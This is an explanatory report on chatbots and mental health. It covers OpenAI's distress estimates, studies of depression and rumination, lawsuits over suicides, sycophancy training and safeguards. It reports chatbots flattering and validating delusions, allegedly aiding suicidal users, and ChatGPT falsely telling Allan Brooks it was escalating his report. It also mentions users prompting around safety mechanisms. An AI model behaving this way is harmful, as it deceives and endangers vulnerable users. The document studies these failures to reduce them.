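In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages translate into large numbers of people:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
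| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. By November 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users. If the percentages had stayed the same, the figures would now be 840,000 for psychosis or mania and 1.8 million for each of the other categories. That is a large assumption, because the models have changed and newer users may differ from earlier ones.

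The 560,000 are people whose messages an automated system flagged as possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and at that rate 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with the condition. OpenAI flagged about a fifth as many users. Most people with schizophrenia are not acutely ill in any given week, and some who are would not write to a chatbot about it.

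Detecting something so rare also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging one in 3,000 of everyone else. The share of users it flags is:

0.0005 × 0.8 + 0.9995 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0007

That is 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's estimate, but about 45% of the people flagged would be false alarms, such as novelists or people asking about a relative. The accuracy figures are invented, but they show how a seemingly small error rate can account for almost half of the total.

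A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people show such signs over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 7.3 million if each person showed them in four weeks of the year.

### Why records and company estimates don't give a rate of harm

The Danish team searched almost three years of notes from 53,974 psychiatric patients and found signs of some kind of harm in 38 of them (0.07%). OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is coincidentally also 0.07%, but it is the share of all users whose messages were flagged in one week. Vanderbilt's 28 patients come to 0.013%, but that search covered only psychosis.

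The hospital figures are almost certainly too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Pew found that one in ten American adults had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. At that rate, about 5,400 of the Danish patients would have done so, 43 times the number whose notes mention a chatbot at all. The comparison is rough, since the countries and years differ. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of such use among patients are largely missing.

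Asking patients about chatbot use once may not be enough. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they have told it. The 19-year-old was in treatment for six weeks before anyone learned what his chatbot, Noah, was advising. A search of health records for "ChatGPT" would have missed him if the chatbot appeared in his notes only as Noah. It would also miss people who fall ill but never reach a clinic.

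Records can also exaggerate the chatbot's role. If a family says ChatGPT made a patient worse, the doctor may write that in the notes, and a researcher who reads them later cannot independently check the claim. Better questioning would find more chatbot users but would not solve this problem. Some users would have fallen ill without a chatbot, as the earlier estimate of coincidental first episodes showed, and neither the hospitals nor OpenAI has measured how many.

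### What would measure the risk

To find out whether chatbots cause new cases of psychosis, researchers would need enormous groups, because a first episode is rare. With r₁ as the yearly rate without the exposure and r₂ as the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is about:

7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

At the average rate used earlier, 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, about 89,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling of the rate. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 6.2 million people in each group, more than the population of Denmark.

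Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger comparison. It could randomly choose which accounts receive a less agreeable model first, and ask users for permission to link their accounts to hospital records. A difference in admissions between the two groups would then be due to the model. This would measure the harm from how agreeable a chatbot is, but not the harm from having a chatbot at all. People who are becoming paranoid might also be the least likely to give permission.

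Relapse is much more common than a first episode, so the clinic trial proposed earlier for dependence, with a few hundred people in each group, could also study relapse. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes work at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, on whether psychosis or heavy chatbot use comes first.

Among patients whose chatbot use was not limited, researchers could compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light use, which rules out differences between people, such as family history, as an explanation. If long conversations came before symptoms in weeks when the patient had been sleeping well, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause.

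The clinics would also have to test for drugs and track missed doses of medication. Otherwise, if a man took mushrooms and had long conversations with ChatGPT in the days before his mania, the data would include only the conversations.

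## Depression, rumination and suicidal thoughts

In psychosis, researchers can look for the point at which a chatbot confirms something false, but in depression there may be no such point. If a man whose wife has left him asks a chatbot every night what he did wrong, its kind and accurate answers can keep him thinking about the loss for another two hours. Such patient attention may prolong his pain, and repeated reassurance may prolong worry.

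### Dwelling on a real loss

In 1993, the psychologists Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow asked people to spend eight minutes thinking either about their own feelings or about neutral things. Depressed participants felt worse after focusing on their feelings and better after the distraction. Neither task changed the mood of people who weren't depressed. If chatbots have a similar effect, a study of the general public could miss it, because most participants would be unaffected.

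Talking problems over with someone else doesn't necessarily help. In a study published in 2007, Amanda Rose and colleagues followed 813 children and teenagers for six months. Girls who often went over problems with their friends became closer to them, but also more depressed and anxious. Boys who did so only became closer. A chatbot could be less harmful than a teenage friend because it has no troubles of its own to add, but it could also be more harmful because it is always available.

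*Why* questions seem to be a large part of the problem. Research by the psychologist Edward Watkins suggests that dwelling on causes and meanings ("Why does everyone leave me?") tends to prolong low mood, while thinking concretely ("What happened that evening, and what could I do now?") can help. A chatbot will readily respond to either kind of question. If it simply answers a depressed person's *why* questions, it will give them more explanations to dwell on.

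In the simulated therapy sessions described earlier, Steenstra and colleagues found that an AI therapist that joined in a patient's hopeless metaphor could end up agreeing that the patient was worthless, without making any factual claim that a safety filter would flag as false.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article from April 2026, also argues that real users can come to harm even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. The harms it lists include compulsive use, broken sleep, withdrawal from other people and an increasingly narrow focus on the chatbot. These are useful warning signs, but depression can cause most of them too, so they are poor evidence of what started the decline.

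### When reassurance brings the worry back

Suppose a woman fears she has offended a friend. She describes their last conversation to a chatbot, which tells her the friend probably didn't mind. She feels relieved, but an hour later she remembers another remark and asks again. Like the man who asked about his neighbours every night, she gets relief without finding out whether her fear is true.

Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask relatives to stop answering requests for reassurance. Lisa Starr and Joanne Davila's 2008 meta-analysis found that excessive reassurance-seeking also has a moderate correlation with depression (0.32) and a weaker one with rejection by other people (0.14).

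A chatbot won't reject anyone for asking too often, which spares the person some pain. But it also won't become impatient as a friend might, so the person may have one less reason to stop asking.

There is little direct evidence about reassurance from chatbots. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists compulsive reassurance-seeking among the problems that the Danish team found in patients' records. So clinicians have seen it, but the records can't show whether the chatbot made anyone's worry last longer than a relative who patiently reassured them would have.

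### Rumination before and after a week with a chatbot

Few experiments have measured rumination directly. *Moodie* (2026) describes a chatbot for people troubled by the fear of missing out, the feeling that others are having rewarding experiences without them. In a small study, participants used either Moodie or an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot for a week. They answered questions before and after about how they respond to unpleasant events, including how much they ruminate and blame themselves.

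Rumination and self-blame fell, and neither chatbot did significantly better than the other. If ordinary chatbots quickly drew people into rumination, the GPT-4o group should have shown some sign of it. But the study didn't compare either chatbot with using none, and people often join a study when a problem is at its worst, so some improvement is likely whatever they do. The study also lasted only a week, and the fear of missing out is much milder than depression.

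The result is therefore slight evidence against a rapid, general increase in rumination, but we can infer very little from it about a depressed person who has talked to a chatbot about the same loss for months.

### Surveys of AI use and depression

The largest survey is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). In April and May 2025, 20,847 adults said how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. About 32% of daily AI users scored that high, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and other differences, daily users had 29% higher odds of scoring 10 or more.

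That difference is real but modest. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while doctors usually look for a change of about five points before they consider a patient meaningfully better or worse. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users. These two differences are too close to tell apart statistically, so there is no evidence here that more use goes with more depression among daily users.

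Some of the survey's findings fit the idea that private conversations with chatbots matter. Using AI for personal purposes was associated with slightly higher scores, while using it for work or school was not, and social media use didn't explain the link. But personal use includes looking up recipes and planning holidays, and the survey had no question about whether people confided in a chatbot.

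The link was also clear only among people aged 25 to 64. It was strongest among those aged 45 to 64, where daily users had 54% higher odds of at least moderate depression. People that age who use AI every day may be unusual in ways the survey didn't measure.

Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with depression leading to AI use, AI use leading to depression, and neither leading to the other.

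Studies of students are less consistent. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms. The 19% who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039, where 1 would be a perfect link), but the coefficients for writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057) were larger. Using AI for programming is unlikely to cause rumination, so these differences may have more to do with the kinds of students who use AI for each purpose, or with the stress of their coursework. The depressive symptoms could again have come before the AI use.

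Abesadze and colleagues also describe a survey by Zhang and others of 1,004 Chinese students, in which those more dependent on chatbots had higher depression scores. Zhang's team assumed in their statistical model that low resilience leads to depression, which in turn leads to dependence, but they couldn't test that order because they questioned students only once. The survey in Paraguay found no significant link between dependence and depression.

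Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice for a study published in 2024. Those with more anxiety and depression at the first survey were more dependent on AI at the second, but dependence at the first survey didn't predict more anxiety or depression later. This gives some support to the view that distress leads to heavy use. But the study is an early one, and adolescents may have used AI quite differently from an adult who confides in ChatGPT every night.

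Randomised trials avoid the question of whether chatbot use or depression came first, but their results differ. Depressive symptoms fell in Kuta's trial of three short ChatGPT conversations a week, whereas mood worsened in the French experiment, where participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day. Frequency might explain the difference, but neither trial varied it, and the trials also differed in participants, length and instructions.

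### How chatbots answer suicidal statements

A person who is thinking about suicide may say so openly, or may mention a setback and then ask a factual question whose answer could help them harm themselves. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested chatbots on both kinds of message, and on messages involving delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive thoughts. Sixteen therapists answered the same messages and responded appropriately 93% of the time, while general-purpose models did so about 80% of the time or less. Some chatbots sold for therapy did even worse. In several cases, a chatbot expressed sympathy about the setback and then answered the dangerous question.

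Also in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones, such as requests for statistics. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. They might answer a question that clinicians considered risky, or refuse to help someone find support.

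Newer models haven't always done better. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. The group used the version for software developers, which lacked some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI added more protections that October, but *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that early independent analyses still found risks. Companies have since replaced the models in all of these tests.

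These tests mostly score one reply to one message, which is the easiest situation for a chatbot. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may give a crisis number at first but that its protections can weaken in a long conversation. This fits how a model works, because after hundreds of messages the safety instructions are a small part of the text it continues. Moore and colleagues studied chat histories that include long conversations, and in some of them chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm. However, these histories came only from people who had reported harm.

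In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know what they would have done without it, and the study couldn't include anyone who had died. Their reports are still a reason to be careful about making chatbots end every conversation in which someone mentions suicide.

### What the families allege

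In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that over about seven months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Four of the seven concern suicides, and the other three concern people who survived. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives the ages of the people who died:

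| Case | Person who died | Part of what the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT gave him information about methods |
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT sent encouraging messages shortly before his death |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 | ChatGPT said it would escalate imminent, specific plans, but nobody acted when he described his |
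| Ceccanti | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | He went back to ChatGPT after a psychotic episode and stopped therapy |

The plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's design as well as to particular messages. They say ChatGPT fostered dependence through its memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy, efforts to keep a conversation going and constant availability. Availability is the most relevant to rumination because it could do harm even if every reply were reasonable. It is also the hardest to call a defect, since people without a therapist value it most.

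Four of the families also allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin family also alleges manslaughter. These allegations are part of civil suits for negligence and are not criminal charges.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he misused the product. The referrals are weak evidence that the conversations were safe, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and later give a dangerous response. If his suicidal thoughts did begin years earlier, ChatGPT is less likely to have started them, but the conversations may still have made him more likely to act on them.

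As with first episodes of psychosis, we can't answer that question by counting cases. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Abesadze and colleagues cite a review of 36 cases from news reports in which the worst outcomes disproportionately involved adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but newspapers are also more likely to report the death of a child. The transcripts are better evidence than the number of cases because they can show whether a chatbot gave someone information or encouragement they didn't already have.

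### Where the cases stand

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together the Raine case, the seven November suits and four later ones. OpenAI supported this, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The judge found the cases complex enough to manage jointly, but did not decide whether the allegations are true. The order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over.

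MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, and that the claims now also cover Microsoft. The courts have so far dealt with procedure, not with whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

More families have sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit from June 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits in October, one of them over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, which the lawyers expect to join the San Francisco proceeding. A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid beliefs. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death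 suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the case. That ruling was about whether the case duplicated one in the state courts, so it doesn't indicate who is likely to win.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, and Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly claim that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful, and they give suicide as one example of the harm. A state can usually win a case over misleading statements without proving that the product caused a particular death. The states could therefore win even if the families lose, but a win for the states wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused a suicide.

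Two legal questions could decide the families' cases before a jury considers the medical evidence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) identifies them as whether the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as free speech and whether Section 230 applies, a law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies, so it is unclear whether Section 230 covers them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of a case about a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. The companies agreed to settle that case in January 2026, so the court never issued a final ruling.

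## What developers have changed and whether it works

The families suing OpenAI call GPT-4o's sycophancy a design defect. In April 2025, months before the first of their suits, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". When someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

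Developers train a chatbot towards replies that score highly, and OpenAI combines several scores. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form:

total score = main score + w × users' score

In an invented example, a candid reply has a main score of 1.0 and a users' score of 0.3, while a flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.9. If the weight on the users' score, w, is 0.5, the candid reply scores higher overall, 1.15 to 1.05. If w is 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. OpenAI believes the users' score weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company changed several other things in the same update, including how the model used memory, so the users' score may explain only part of the problem.

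Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users approved. It finished the release on a Friday, added corrective instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since promised to block a release over this kind of behaviour even when users like the model.

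The episode is good evidence that training choices can change how readily a chatbot validates people, and that users' approval is a poor test of safety. It provides little evidence about how many people were harmed, because the update lasted only a few days.

### Retrained replies

OpenAI's largest published effort since then concerns what ChatGPT writes to people in distress. The company drew up detailed guides to good and bad replies for three kinds of conversation and trained GPT-5 to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these results:

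| Subject of the conversation | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated reduction in substandard replies in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

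The automated scores are the most impressive evidence but the least independent. OpenAI wrote the scoring rules, chose the conversations and trained the model on the same idea of a good reply. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that language models graded the replies.

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement. For every 100 undesired replies GPT-4o gave about severe symptoms, the new model gave 61. The automated figures compare the new model with a different older model, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. OpenAI also chose unusually difficult conversations, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins, so a score of 92% is more precise than the clinical judgement it is based on.

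One of OpenAI's examples shows how it is training its models to respond. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a breathing exercise and suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. This is far better than agreeing, but the reply is long and disputes the belief directly, which clinicians do less often in a crisis. It ends by asking which part feels most frightening, which could keep a sleepless person typing, although leaving someone that frightened alone could be worse.

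OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, released the following month, did slightly worse on the mental health test, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee the same for its successor.

### Routing, reminders and crisis referral

Other safeguards work outside the model's training. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the system makes this choice for each message and that ChatGPT names the model in use if the user asks (quoted in Willison, 2025). The new model still has to continue a conversation that the old one helped write, which could limit the benefit of switching.

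ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions. OpenAI reports no separate results for these reminders. The user decides whether to stop, and someone who is manic late at night is unlikely to feel tired enough to do so.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which carry information about earlier signs of danger into later replies. They address cases where someone hints at a plan and much later asks a question that looks harmless. But they cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help someone who has a growing delusion but doesn't mention violence or suicide.

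Anthropic uses a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines from a directory covering more than 170 countries. The banner doesn't depend on Claude's reply, so it can appear even when the reply is bad. Anthropic doesn't report how many people then contact a helpline.

OpenAI has a small team of human reviewers who look at apparent plans to hurt others and may refer an imminent threat to the police. When it described this system in 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. It has also proposed ways to involve a person's close contacts in a crisis. Anthropic has procedures for assessing a user's risk when someone else raises a concern.

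A chatbot can falsely claim to be getting a user help. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe he was saving the world. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through more than a million words of the episode and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Flagging messages helps only if the company then intervenes in the conversation.

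### Can a chatbot recover once it has agreed?

To test whether its models could recover from poor replies, Anthropic had them continue real conversations that older Claude models had handled, sometimes badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, as Mehta and colleagues also found. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

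The results for sycophancy were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. It thinks Haiku did better because it was trained to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, while Opus was warmer. But in new conversations, where one Claude model played the user and another graded the replies, all the 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. So a model can do well in new conversations and still fail someone who has been talking to an agreeable chatbot for weeks.

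A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a brief correction stops a model from affirming delusions only temporarily. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) used simulated users to present delusional claims to several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling a model to be honest, or asking it to assess its own replies, made it challenge the claims, but within a few turns it went back to affirming them. The model criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation.

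If that holds more widely, a developer could have a second copy of the model examine each new claim without seeing the conversation that produced it. Menzel and colleagues' breakup chatbot already uses a second model call to check the first. Starting a new conversation would also help, but only if the person doesn't paste the old theory into it.

### Outside tests and newer models

Transluce, a research group, ran the broadest independent test, covering 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 invented users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, then used automated judges to check for 14 behaviours it had defined with clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on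 the model, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

That is a large improvement, including for Google, on a test the developers didn't score. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised data on real use, and they and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access under legal agreements, but Transluce published its transcripts so that others can check the scoring. It could test the older models only through the API, the connection that software developers use, and they may have behaved differently in the phone apps. For current models, Transluce found that the apps were generally no safer than the API, apart from their crisis banners.

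Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated someone's situation as a practical task. For example, a model might help a user write a story even when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. A chatbot could make the same mistake by writing a manic person's business plan, even if it didn't praise the idea.

Transluce's test predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the developers' reports on their own 2026 models are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing Claude.ai's standing instructions. It also found that Claude Opus 5's replies meant to reduce harm were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude.ai's instructions also improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.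 A journaling or companion app built on one of these models has its own instructions, so its users don't automatically get these corrections.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations and also refuses fewer harmless requests. This claim covers many kinds of dangerous request, so it can't be used to judge how Astra answers a delusional user. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies about mental health over a whole conversation.

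Most of these tests concern emergencies, but someone reflecting on a failed marriage may never have one. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents test conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, about a wider range of problems, such as stress and difficult relationships. The benchmark is public, so outsiders can run it on any model. It scores only the model's replies, so it doesn't measure what people do afterwards, such as whether they talk to their spouse.

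### Age limits

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to children. OpenAI (2025) instead tries to predict who is under 18 and directs them to a version of ChatGPT with more protections. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In an earlier assessment of Claude, the group praised its crisis resources but advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support, because it couldn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. Age limits also don't protect adults such as Ms. A, who was 26.

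### Designs that slow reflection down

Crisis safeguards take effect once something looks wrong. Developers could also change how a chatbot answers ordinary questions about a person's life, so that it leaves more of the interpreting to them. The Decoder describes an example from Anthropic's research in which someone asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude confirms this without asking questions, it may distort the person's view of the relationship.

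Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late one evening that her partner has cancelled dinner twice and then sent flowers. She asks whether he is manipulating her.

In the version that elaborates, the chatbot explains that some people use gifts to keep a partner attached after letting them down. She remembers that he also brought flowers after an argument in spring. The chatbot calls this a cycle, says her uncertainty may be one of its effects, and offers to write a message confronting him. By midnight, without having asked him anything, she has a theory of the relationship and a draft accusing him of abuse.

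In the version that slows down, the chatbot asks how he explained the cancellations and whether she is ever afraid of him. He told her his office was being audited, and she isn't afraid of him. The chatbot says the flowers could be an apology or an attempt to avoid the subject, and asks what would help her tell the difference. She decides to see whether he suggests another evening. The chatbot says it can't judge his motives from two cancelled dinners and suggests that she ask him or talk to a friend who knows them both. It doesn't offer another interpretation or save a note describing him as manipulative.

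In the second conversation, the chatbot asks questions before interpreting, leaves room for another explanation and sends her back to people who know more. The question about fear matters because a patient, balanced reply could be dangerous to someone whose partner really is abusive. The approach also has limits in psychosis, because a person may follow the advice to ask and take the answer as further proof of a delusion.

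Memory is harder to get right. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Deleting all notes would keep the chatbot from bringing up a theory about the user's partner again next month, but it would also erase a warning that the user had recently been suicidal. Developers could instead store only the warning.

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, propose a fuller set of changes under the name "reflective interpretability". Users should be able to make sense of how a reply came about, know in advance what the chatbot won't do, and have help interpreting its replies instead of taking them as instructions. The proposal borrows four practices from mental health care:

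- **Role induction:** when a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot explains what it can and can't do and asks what kind of help the person wants.
- **Advance directives:** the person describes their own signs of crisis beforehand and chooses a response, such as more reality testing or a suggestion to call someone they trust.
- **Intervention titration:** the chatbot regularly asks which approach is helping and adjusts it, much as a psychiatrist adjusts a dose.
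- **Recourse:** the person can report a harmful conversation to a team that investigates and replies.

Advance directives seem especially suited to mania, because people can make decisions while well that they couldn't make during an episode. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask in advance for short replies and no help with business plans whenever she has gone two nights without sleep. The chatbot would need a way to detect the lost sleep, and she could still open another app. Pendse and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they warn that extra steps may put off people who came to a chatbot because it was easy. Explanations could also make an unreliable reply look more authoritative.

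### What it costs to intervene

False alarms are an even bigger problem when flagging single messages than when counting users each week. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught all of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, only about one in 11 flags would be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next. If p is the chance that a flag is correct, B the benefit of intervening when it is and C the harm of intervening when it isn't, then acting is worthwhile on average when:

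p > C / (B + C)

A helpline banner does little harm if it appears by mistake. If C is a fiftieth of B, the banner is worth showing when p exceeds 2%. Phoning a relative by mistake could expose a secret or start a family conflict. If C is half of B for the call, p has to exceed 33%. With the detector above, a banner would be reasonable but a phone call would not. The error rate, benefits and harms are invented, but the example shows why one detector shouldn't trigger every safeguard.

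A mistaken intervention can feel like rejection to the user. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which users were shocked when a safety mechanism suddenly cut them off from a subject they had been discussing. Some then wrote prompts to get round it and continued with less protection. Others may stop using the chatbot, which could be a loss for someone on a four-month waiting list, or for the users who said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme, asks researchers to count both needless refusals and harmful replies as failures.

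To intervene, a company has to infer a person's mental state from private messages. A wrong inference could carry over into later conversations, and a correct one is sensitive medical information that the person may never have agreed to share. The survey respondent who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but not a therapist, might stop if the chatbot, like a therapist, could alert someone.

### Evidence from people at risk

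OpenAI's figures for live use come closest to a test on people at risk, because some of the people using ChatGPT were presumably psychotic, manic or suicidal. But the figures count ChatGPT's replies, and neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's includes data on whether users slept, saw a doctor or recovered. Transluce used simulated users, as did Shimgekar and colleagues in their test of replies adjusted to DelusionScore.

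Some of the slower designs have been tested on real people, though mostly people at lower risk. Kim and colleagues gave their staged journaling chatbot to patients with depression, but had no control group. Menzel and colleagues tested a breakup chatbot and Kirk and colleagues tested less relationship-seeking models, but neither study selected participants for mental illness. There is even less evidence yet for routing, break reminders and involving trusted contacts.

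Before Ms. A's second admission, her delusion returned largely without encouragement from GPT-5, so better replies alone may have only a limited effect.

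## What clinicians advise and what the law requires

Pierre and colleagues report that Ms. A went back to ChatGPT after her first hospital stay. She named it "Alfred", told it to act as her therapist and talked to it at length about whether a boy liked her. A psychiatrist could have discussed her chatbot use along with her sleep and medication, but only if they knew about it.

### Asking about chatbot use

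*Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026) recommends that clinicians ask patients about their AI use. According to Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), Saba and Weeks advise asking what patients found helpful or problematic and offering to explain the risks, including the loss of privacy. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) also tells clinicians to ask, and to make any agreed use fit the patient's relapse-prevention plan.

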